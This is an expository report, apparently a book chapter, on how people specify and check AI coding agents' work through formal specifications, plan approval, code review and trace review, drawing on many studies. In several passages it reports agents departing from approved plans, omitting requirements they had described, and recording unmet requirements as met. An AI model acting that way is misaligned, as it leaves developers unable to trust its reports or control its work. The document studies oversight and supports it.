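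Lahiri applied these measures to specifications written by GPT-4 in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. One specification, for a function that finds the items two lists have in common, required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it did not require every common item to be in the result, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Across the evaluation, the measures revealed three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors, all of which the human labellers had missed. The evaluation doesn't show how many errors people had caught.

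The measures can't reveal a mistake that the developer makes in both the examples and the specification. Asking the requester about concrete cases, as TiCoder does, is one way to get independent examples. The altered outputs also need to resemble mistakes that people and models make, because a postcondition that rejects empty and scrambled lists may still accept a refund that is one month short.

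Real bugs are a harder test than altered outputs. In work Lahiri summarises, language models wrote postconditions from plain descriptions of what functions should do, and the researchers checked them against real bugs in large Java projects. The postconditions caught only one bug in eight, though these included some that an older tool, which infers rules from a program's behaviour, had missed. The models were of GPT-4's generation, so current ones may do better.

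When the code already exists, a tool can alter the program instead of its output. Fonseca and colleagues built one that disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If a damaged program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the damaged part did. On three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover that the server could repeat requests without breaking its specification. The tool runs these attempts automatically, but a person then has to decide whether the missing requirement matters, and the researchers and IronFleet's developers disagreed about that.

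Fonseca and colleagues also tried to prove something absurd from IronFleet's specification. They combined it with the specification of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. The refund developer could similarly ask an agent to prove that the refund specification permits paying nothing to a customer with three unused months. If the agent succeeds, the specification is too weak. The researchers recommend that people who did not write the specification devise such checks.

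Schock reports that Google DeepMind tested its Signal specification by putting two bugs that developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure. Old bugs are realistic, which random alterations often aren't, but the test used only two, and both were the kind of bug that somebody had already thought of.

### What people still have to do

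As proofs take less effort to produce, people are left to choose the properties, read their formal versions and check the assumptions behind them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, describe this shift in *The proof is in the spec*. They cite a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had a model write formal versions of a software kit's code and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. A specification that a model derives from the code can expose contradictions and timing faults, but like any oracle drawn from the code, it can repeat the code's errors.

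Choosing properties doesn't have to take long, especially when one property covers a lot of code. A reviewer can realistically read one rule with care, and Lahiri notes that a single well-chosen rule about a data structure can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

People may not read formal specifications well enough to catch their errors. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether formal rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. They tended to call specifications valid, so they did worst on the faulty ones, and those familiar with formal methods were often overconfident. The rules used a logic about events over time, so developers might do better with ordinary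 postconditions such as "the output is in order", which are easier to read. But wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous error, because the work can then be proved to meet the wrong rule. Lahiri's reviewers also made this error, and Fonseca and colleagues admit that they did not notice IronFleet's omission at first.

An agent can translate a formal rule back into plain language for the developer. This helps only if the translation is accurate, and an agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the request's wording instead of describing what the rule does. Showing the developer concrete consequences of the rule, such as a $90 refund in month nine, is safer because the developer can reject a wrong one without knowing formal logic.

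Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover it depends on do. Verifying compiled programs leaves fewer assumptions to check, but they still include how the processor and Linux behave. For the refund feature, they would also include how the payment company's system really behaves, which the developer can learn only by running the code against it.

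Keles also worries about who will do this checking. Users of older verified systems such as CompCert could rely on years of scrutiny by other researchers, who reviewed the proofs, built on them and found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and that kind of scrutiny can't keep up. Keles wants people to name the properties proved and the assumptions behind them instead of calling software verified. Such a list shows a requester which failures are left to look for.

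Some software has few properties worth proving. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and customer demands but no formula. In the refund feature, the payment limit and the calculation of unused months suit formal specification, but the developer has to watch support staff use the refund button to learn whether they understand it.

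## Approving the agent's plan before it acts

A developer who has written no requirements, tests or formal rules can let the agent write a plan and then correct it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the "plan mode" that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer for this. The agent first reads the files related to the request, traces how data moves between them and runs commands, all without changing the program. It then drafts a plan of which files it will change and how. The developer reads the draft, asks for revisions in the chat or, in some tools, edits the text, and accepts it. The agent starts changing code only after that, using the accepted plan as its instructions.

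The plan lets the requester see how the agent has understood the request while a misreading is still easy to correct. Suppose the draft plan for the refund task includes the line "When a customer cancels, refund the latest payment in full." The developer realises that a customer who leaves in month nine would get $120, and changes the line to cover only the unused months. If the draft contains only "Call the refund function from the cancellation page," the agent may be making the same wrong assumption, but the developer can't see it in the plan. A plan also can't reveal mistakes the agent has yet to make, such as forgetting to add up earlier refunds.

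### People at the planning and execution stages

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people improve an agent's results by editing its plan, guiding it as it acts, or both. They analysed results from 248 paid participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific and divided into four groups. Everyone used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for the same six simulated everyday tasks, which included setting alarms, paying a credit card bill and booking flights.

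Two groups could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the agent's plan, while the other two had to use the plan as drafted. One group of each kind guided the execution. In these groups, the agent turned each step into a single action, such as creating an alarm, and the participant could approve the action, give feedback or choose a different one. In the other two, the agent carried out the plan by itself.

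| Tasks with a correct result | Neither | Guided execution only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Task 1: currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Task 4: alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Task 6: trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The averages did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the effects on individual tasks went in opposite directions. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The draft plan put both transactions in one step, and because the system allowed only one action per step, the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step fixed the problem. No one who was unable to edit the plan got a correct result, and most people who could edit it also failed.

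The alarm plan was correct at the start, and editing made it worse. Its average quality on a five-point scale fell from 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, and fewer participants ended up with the right alarms. Editing also lowered the quality of the other two correct plans. Two more plans were flawed, and editing improved neither.

In the travel task the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nothing in the plan showed this. People guiding the execution could see the itinerary and replace it, which raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%.

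People failed to repair flawed plans partly because those plans looked fine. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, people trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, about 87% of the time. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so some of that trust was reasonable. But the currency plan never worked as drafted, and 80–89% of these participants trusted it. People who could edit the plans judged them no better. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

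The experiment is a poor test of whether plans reveal specification gaps. The researchers chose the requests and wrote out the details, so participants had no unstated wishes of their own to add. To repair the currency plan, participants had to understand the system's rule of one action per step. Plan approval is supposed to draw out a different kind of knowledge, such as what a developer reading a refund plan knows about the company's policy.

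Guiding execution also differs from reviewing a finished result, because participants saw each action before the agent took it and could replace it immediately. Someone reviewing finished work has to find the wrong action among all the others, perhaps after the agent has sent the money. The travel result is therefore better evidence about monitoring an agent live than about reviewing its work afterwards.

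The model is also old. Even with a high-quality plan, it failed about a third of the time, often because it could not produce a valid action. Guiding every action would probably help a current agent less. Current agents probably also draft better plans, so people would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to damage a plan that was already correct.

He et al. conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. The group involved at both stages reached 58% when the analysis left out cases in which editing had made the plan worse, but 56% is the fairer figure because it includes them. That small gain over full automation took extra time. The researchers had estimated 30 minutes for the whole study, and they paid this group for ten more minutes. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

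### Approving plans without reading them closely

Developers have other demands on their time, and many skim plans. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use plans. Six skimmed them, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page, and later found that a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. One said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

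Skimming a plan is reasonable for a developer who will read the code carefully. But another interviewee barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the design in the plan. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also checked plans instead of code, which fits the researchers' conclusion that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The two habits are dangerous together, because nobody examines the important questions if the person approving the plan relies on the code reviewer to catch mistakes and the reviewer assumes the plan has settled those questions.

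Even a careful reader can't catch a mistake in a plan if catching it requires a fact that neither the reader nor the agent knows. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a network connection the company did not allow. The rule was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head."

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports field data on how often developers approve plans at Atlassian, the company behind the task tracker Jira. Atlassian built a system called HULA into Jira for its own engineers. One agent picks the files to change and drafts a plan for each. The engineer can edit the file list and the plans, or add instructions and ask for a new draft. Once the engineer approves the plan, a second agent writes the code, and the engineer decides whether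 to submit it as a pull request.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Engineer started a task | 663 |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 |
| HULA produced code | 376 |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 |
| Team merged the pull request | 56 |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 22% of the approved plans led to a pull request and 13% to merged code. Approving a plan was therefore a much lower hurdle than accepting the work. Most approvals were not necessarily mistakes, since a sound plan can lead to bad code and some engineers may have approved a plan just to see what the agent would write. In a survey, 41% of participating engineers agreed that the plans accurately matched the task descriptions. This isn't directly comparable to the approval rate, which is a share of plans rather than engineers.

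Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also tested the planner without human help. On SWE-bench Verified, it identified an average of 86% of the files that needed changing, but on Atlassian's own past tasks it found only 30%. Atlassian's task descriptions were shorter, with a median of 75 tokens against 295. This may not be the only cause of the lower result, since Atlassian's tasks also needed larger changes. A plan that omits most of the necessary files can still look complete to an engineer who doesn't know that part of the program.

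### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool to direct a reader's limited attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. The agent must list its assumptions and say whether each is based on code it has read, an outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. In the refund task, "cancelling refunds the whole payment" would appear as an unsupported assumption. The plan also lists important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with criteria for judging whether the work is done. Waypoint hides technical details until the reader opens them. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion.

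Sixteen developers, most with five years' experience or less, tried Waypoint. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager they had not worked on before. One feature was a trash folder from which users could restore deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. They planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They stopped once they had approved a plan, and agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help.

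Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode, including the time agents spent on revisions. Participants sent plans back 21 times in each condition, but made more separate comments and requests with Waypoint (83 against 54). With Waypoint, they more often asked for tests or other evidence (20 against 6) or corrected what the software should do (15 against 7), and less often addressed the plan's layout (7 against 12). One participant, for example, specified that the trash folder should keep bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained. In seven of the 32 sessions, the participant made no comments or requests.

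The researchers then checked whether the agents had done what participants added to the plans. Of the additions they could assess, agents carried out 31 of 33 from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary plans. Waypoint's advantage was mostly in verification. Of the seven additions that agents did not complete from ordinary plans, six asked for tests, a final check or delivery in small increments, and the seventh was a code restructuring that the agent only began. One of the two misses with Waypoint was a missing screen for restoring deleted bookmarks, which users would notice. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each criterion as it works and record the evidence, which may explain the difference better than the longer human review does.

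The study's main tests, which were based on the feature requests, can't show whether either way of reviewing plans leaves fewer failures, because every implementation passed them, including 16 that agents produced without any plan. The tests covered the database and server but not the screens. One agent working from an ordinary plan stopped after the server code, leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. Its work still passed every test, but it failed type checking, an automatic check that the parts of a program use data consistently.

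Fifteen of the 16 Waypoint implementations passed type checking, compared with 13 of the 16 from ordinary plans. No Waypoint implementation broke an existing test, but two from ordinary plans did. These differences favour Waypoint but are too small to rely on. Nobody reviewed the finished code, so the study does not show which faults a reviewer would have caught, or whether using the extra ten minutes for review would have done more good.

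Participants said they were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a short quiz about the program and their plan. The quiz had only three questions and 16 people took it, so it could easily have failed to detect a real improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to treat confidence in a plan as evidence of understanding. The same problem affects people reviewing finished work.

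### Agents that depart from the plan

An approved plan is only an instruction, and agents don't always follow instructions. One practitioner Felder and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, only 12–25% of runs, depending on the model, completed all the plan's checkable steps in order. The rate was 13–26% for plans with four or five steps and 4–16% for plans with six or seven. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, agents kept to the plan in 42–68% of runs. The measure is strict, because a run fails if it skips or reorders a single step, even when doing so was sensible.

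The researchers also tried control software that made the agent follow the structure of its plan. Success rose from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified and from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Closer adherence may not explain all of the improvement, because the method that worked best on the household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied how the quality of a plan affects the result. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent across four models. The agent's task was to fix real bugs, and its standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and validate the change.

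Their compliance score combines three numbers between 0 and 1. These are the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a figure that falls as the agent adds phases of its own. The score is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has done two of the four phases, so its score is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

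All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. They still followed parts of it without instructions, evidently because their training had taught them much of the same routine. Liu and colleagues also found that leaving a phase out of the plan did more harm overall than giving no plan. That result is partly due to one model, DeepSeek-R1, which often failed to format its commands correctly when the plan changed. Repeating the plan every five steps improved every model's success rate, probably because the original instructions lose influence as the agent's record of its work grows.

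Sometimes an agent is right to depart from the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped writing a test to reproduce easy bugs, where the bug report already contained enough information. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, an agent following the standard plan wrote a faulty test, then kept changing the code in failed attempts to pass it. A mistaken step in an approved plan could cause the same problem.

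Nobody approved the plans in either study. The plans in Liu and colleagues' study also described a working procedure rather than what the finished software should do. A developer approving the refund plan cares less about whether the agent opens files in the planned order than about whether the refund is the right amount. The Waypoint study has less evidence on that point, but it is more encouraging. Agents carried out 42 of the 51 additions the researchers could assess, and only one of the nine misses clearly left out something users would see.

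### When approval works as specification

Approving a plan adds to the specification when the requester contributes something the agent did not know, such as the rule about unused months. The agent then has better instructions, and a later reviewer has a better standard to check against. If the requester changes nothing, the agent works from the instructions it wrote for itself. That does no harm if the plan was right. If the plan was wrong, the requester has missed an error, as a reviewer does when passing faulty code, and may check the code less carefully because the plan seemed sound. The time spent on approval then prevents no failures, and less careful checking lowers the catch rate dₖ in the formula for escaped failures.

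A requester is more likely to contribute to a plan that describes concrete results, such as the $120 refund in month nine, than to one that only lists files. A file list may still help a developer who knows the program well spot an omission. The developer can ask the agent to start with its assumptions about behaviour, giving an example of each, and end with the file list.

Plans can also make later review possible. One practitioner Felder and colleagues interviewed recalled working without plans at first and getting "a huge changeset that I cannot review." Even if a plan reveals no misunderstanding by the agent, it can split the refund feature into one patch for cancellations and another for partial refunds, so the reviewer has less to understand at once.

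Because an agent may ignore approved corrections, the developer should also turn the important ones into tests, such as the one that checks for a $30 refund in month nine.

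## Human review of finished work

Even with tests and an approved plan, someone has to accept or reject the finished patch. Software teams have reviewed one another's work for about fifty years, and how many problems they find depends heavily on how they review it.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Michael Fagan developed formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s. A team of about four people received the code and the design it was supposed to implement. Each person studied both alone, and then the team went through the code in a meeting of at most two hours, covering roughly 100 lines an hour. A moderator made sure the defects were fixed. At that pace, a developer with 20 minutes could review about 35 lines of the refund patch.

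Barry Boehm and Victor Basili's 2001 summary of published results reported that peer reviews caught between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. Such figures usually count a defect only if somebody eventually found it, so the true shares are probably lower. Boehm and Basili also reported that reviewers who read from an assigned viewpoint, such as a tester's or a user's, caught 35% more defects than reviewers who weren't assigned one.

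Most teams now use a lighter process, which researchers call modern code review. One or two colleagues read a patch in a web tool when they have time, without a meeting and often after reading only the author's description. The patches are usually much smaller than the modules that inspection teams reviewed, and patch authors hope for an answer within hours.

When Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013, developers named finding defects as their main reason for doing it. But only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code, such as making it easier to read. Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported in 2015 that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. A reviewer who caught every defect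 might still comment mostly on style, so these percentages don't show what share of defects reviewers find. But because most comments concern other things, a long discussion on a pull request is weak evidence that anyone checked what the code does.

### An experiment with code that looked fine

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how often people notice a coding agent's mistake when nothing draws attention to it. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each did six small tasks on a program that manages classes and members. In each task, an agent wrote one function, which the participant could read, edit, run on their own inputs and ask the agent about. Participants could hand in the code only after it passed automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

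The researchers controlled the agent's output so that, of each person's six jobs, two came back correct, two had an error that made the checks fail, and two had a seeded fault that the checks did not detect. In the billing job, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen the full charge instead of zero.

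Participants readily spotted the errors that made the checks fail, but silent faults were much harder to spot. Of the 71 jobs with silent faults and usable results, participants resolved 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved jobs (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

All participants had the full written requirements and could reopen them at any time. The faults were departures from those requirements, yet most were still in the work people handed in. The earlier worked example assumed that ten minutes of review with a specification would catch half of all departures. Here people spent an average of just under eight minutes on the whole job, including the agent's work and any repairs. Because everyone had the requirements, the experiment can't show how much they helped, but it does show that giving reviewers a specification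 isn't enough to make review effective.

Resolved jobs took an average of 10.8 minutes and unresolved ones 5.8. Anyone who found a fault also had to repair it, which takes time, so the difference doesn't establish that spending longer would resolve more jobs. The results for the individual jobs are another reason to doubt that it would.

| Job | Silent fault | Resolved | Average minutes | Average confidence (1–5) |
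|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that start just as another ends | 1 of 12 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
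| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Participants spent the least time on billing and did best on it. They spent almost nine minutes on class times, and only one person in twelve resolved the fault. Many people think of testing a refund in a billing program, but few think of testing two classes that meet at exactly 10:00. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends on which six faults the researchers chose, and could have been much higher or lower with a different six.

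### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test inputs and recorded actions to trace how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| How the attempt ended | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but one unrelated to the fault | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
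| Recognised the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the fault | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Most of these participants did some checking, either by rerunning the example from the instructions or by asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the fault in the tags.

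The five people who misread the evidence of a fault had chosen the right test. They needed to work out the correct result before looking at the program's, because a plausible number on the screen is easy to accept. The four who recognised a fault without fixing it had still detected it. Including those four, participants noticed 32 of the 71 faults, or 45%.

A reviewer could avoid the most common failure by turning each written requirement into a test case with an expected result before reading any code. For the refund limit, the reviewer would try to refund $70 twice and expect a refusal. The experiment didn't test this method, which would depend on choosing good cases. In the billing job, for example, a test with a cancelled charge was relevant to the requirements but would not have revealed that the code ignored refunds.

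More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent faults. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The skill gap is a problem for teams that use agents to let people build things they could not have written themselves, because those people are also the least able to check the result.

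Reviewers' ratings of their own work are only partly useful. Confidence hardly differed between resolved and unresolved jobs, but participants rated their checking as more thorough on the jobs they resolved (4.14 against 3.49 out of 5). This rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people rate all their checking as thorough. Software that monitors reviewers would have trouble judging their work any better. People who resolved a fault spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

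After three jobs, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. In the next three, they resolved 51% of the silent faults, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their tests were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, as may the fact that participants had just learned the agent's work could contain hidden faults. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions."

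That kind of alertness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a job with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct job came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the effect holds up, it matters for ordinary work, where a reviewer may see many correct changes between two faulty ones.

The jobs were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. But four of every six jobs contained an error, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work, and a fault is much easier to find in a single function than in a patch spread over 20 files. It isn't clear whether the 39% would be higher or lower in real work.

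### Checking agents that use the web

Some agents operate a web browser, for example to compare prices or fill in forms. The finished work may be one sentence, such as "annual passes would save you $84". So the reviewer has to judge the answer from a trace, a record of the pages the agent visited, the actions it took and its reasons.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets people edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read the trace.

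In the first study, participants worked with the agent on three set tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching. This was a specification gap, since the request didn't specify where the family lived, and the final answer didn't show that the agent had made a choice.

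For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of a finished trace by hand and compared them. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a paragraph explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. The last listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether the answer was correct. The third study compared the ordinary trace with a display that put the list of requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked the two.

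In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) analysed 96 agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. The rest included loading home pages and retrying failed searches. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the pages that the answer is based on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters restored and the relevant parts highlighted. In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched Highland Park instead. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location highlighted and correct it there. Fourteen people from a university compared HANSEL with a display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both gave access to the full trace.

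| Study | Display | Wrong answers caught | Average seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Magentic-UI study | Flowchart of steps | 39% | 391 |
| | Explanation with links | 52% | 390 |
| | Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 |
| Third Magentic-UI study | Ordinary trace | 54% | 233 |
| | Combined display | 54% | 221 |
| HANSEL study | Answer with source links | 61% | 168 |
| | HANSEL | 68% | 130 |

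Only rows from the same study can be compared. In the HANSEL study, "caught" means the participant replaced the agent's wrong answer with the right one, and the times cover only tasks that ended with a right answer.

The list of requirements and assumptions did best in the second study, and participants praised the assumptions in particular, but it was also the slowest display. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. The advantage disappeared in the third study, which was a fairer test. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

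One reason may be that the new display relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent's trace recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green tick beside it, even when the agent was wrong. The researchers did this deliberately, because a real tool would have to rely on the same trace. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

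Many people in the second study accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price. The flowchart, which showed little except the steps, had the lowest catch rate. Developers who approve a plausible plan and then trust the code make a similar mistake.

Review was clearly faster with HANSEL, but the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The share of correct final answers was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, including tasks the agent had already got right. Confidence rose much more, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. HANSEL also missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered necessary for checking. Neither controlled study showed a useful improvement in finding errors, but both had too few participants to rule one out.

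Faster review at the same catch rate is still useful, because the reviewer can check more work or spend the saved time on the specification. However, Zhang and colleagues watched their participants and asked them for correct answers. People working alone might respond to the extra confidence by checking less.

### How much there is to review

These experiments gave people one small result at a time, but in software companies the amount of code waiting for review has grown quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone multiplied lines of code by about 17 and pull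 requests by 2.5. Releases, the versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at later stages, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At a value that low, the two are poor substitutes, so even unlimited code would produce only a limited increase in finished software unless the human work also sped up. The pattern fits a shortage of reviewers, but it would also fit a shortage of people to test or launch new products. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

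Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from an analytics company whose customers track their own engineering work to measure review. The August version of the paper compares 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) gives the November version's main figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

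| Measure | Change after firms adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +60% |
| Duration of the review once begun | +59% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Labour spent on review (estimate) | +43% |
| Tasks completed | +14% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

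Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve changes without reading them, but concludes from these figures that the typical firm "responds by reading harder." The longer reviews and extra comments support that. But the labour spent on review grew by about the same percentage as the volume of code, which suggests that reviewers put in roughly as much effort per line as before. This comparison is rough because the labour figure is an estimate. A review that stays open 59% longer may mostly be waiting for the author to revise the code or for the reviewer to return to it.

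The steady number of bug reports could also mean either that reviewers are catching the additional faults, as Woodruff interprets it, or that those faults have escaped and nobody has noticed them yet. The paper has no data on outages or other incidents, and firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be more careful than most. Both economics papers measure how much work gets through and how fast, but not escaped failures.

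Hiring more reviewers would not quickly solve the problem. People who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A newcomer could check the refund patch against the written rules but would not know that an older part of the billing program resends unanswered requests.

In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44% of the 230 agent-written changes studied had no human reviewer on record, though the developer who gave the agent the task may have read the code before submitting it. Developers merged these changes between 7 May and 5 June 2026, in GitHub projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, but with so few changes per agent, the differences may have little to do with the agents. A single month of data can't show whether merging without a recorded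 human reviewer is becoming more common. Approval became slower over several years at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, but those firms are a different population.

Management targets can encourage less careful review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merges. A team can reach such a target by doing more good work or by approving changes with less scrutiny, and the merge count doesn't show which. Woodruff makes the same point about time to approval, which falls both when reviewers understand changes faster and when they stop reading.

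### A case from real use

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a project whose operator could not read the code. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, including its scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and compared the answers with six months of project records.

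The operator approved each proposed approach before the agent began. A separate agent reviewed the code, and the operator then tried each change on a private copy of the platform before releasing it. These trials worked well for anything visible, such as a page or a scheduling step, but didn't work for properties that nobody can see by using the program, such as whether a backup is usable. For those, the operator depended on monitors and audits that agents had also built, and several of these failed without warning.

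Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported that as a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks never ran and 88 of the other 90 passed, this method would give a pass rate of 98% instead of 88%. In the most damaging incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

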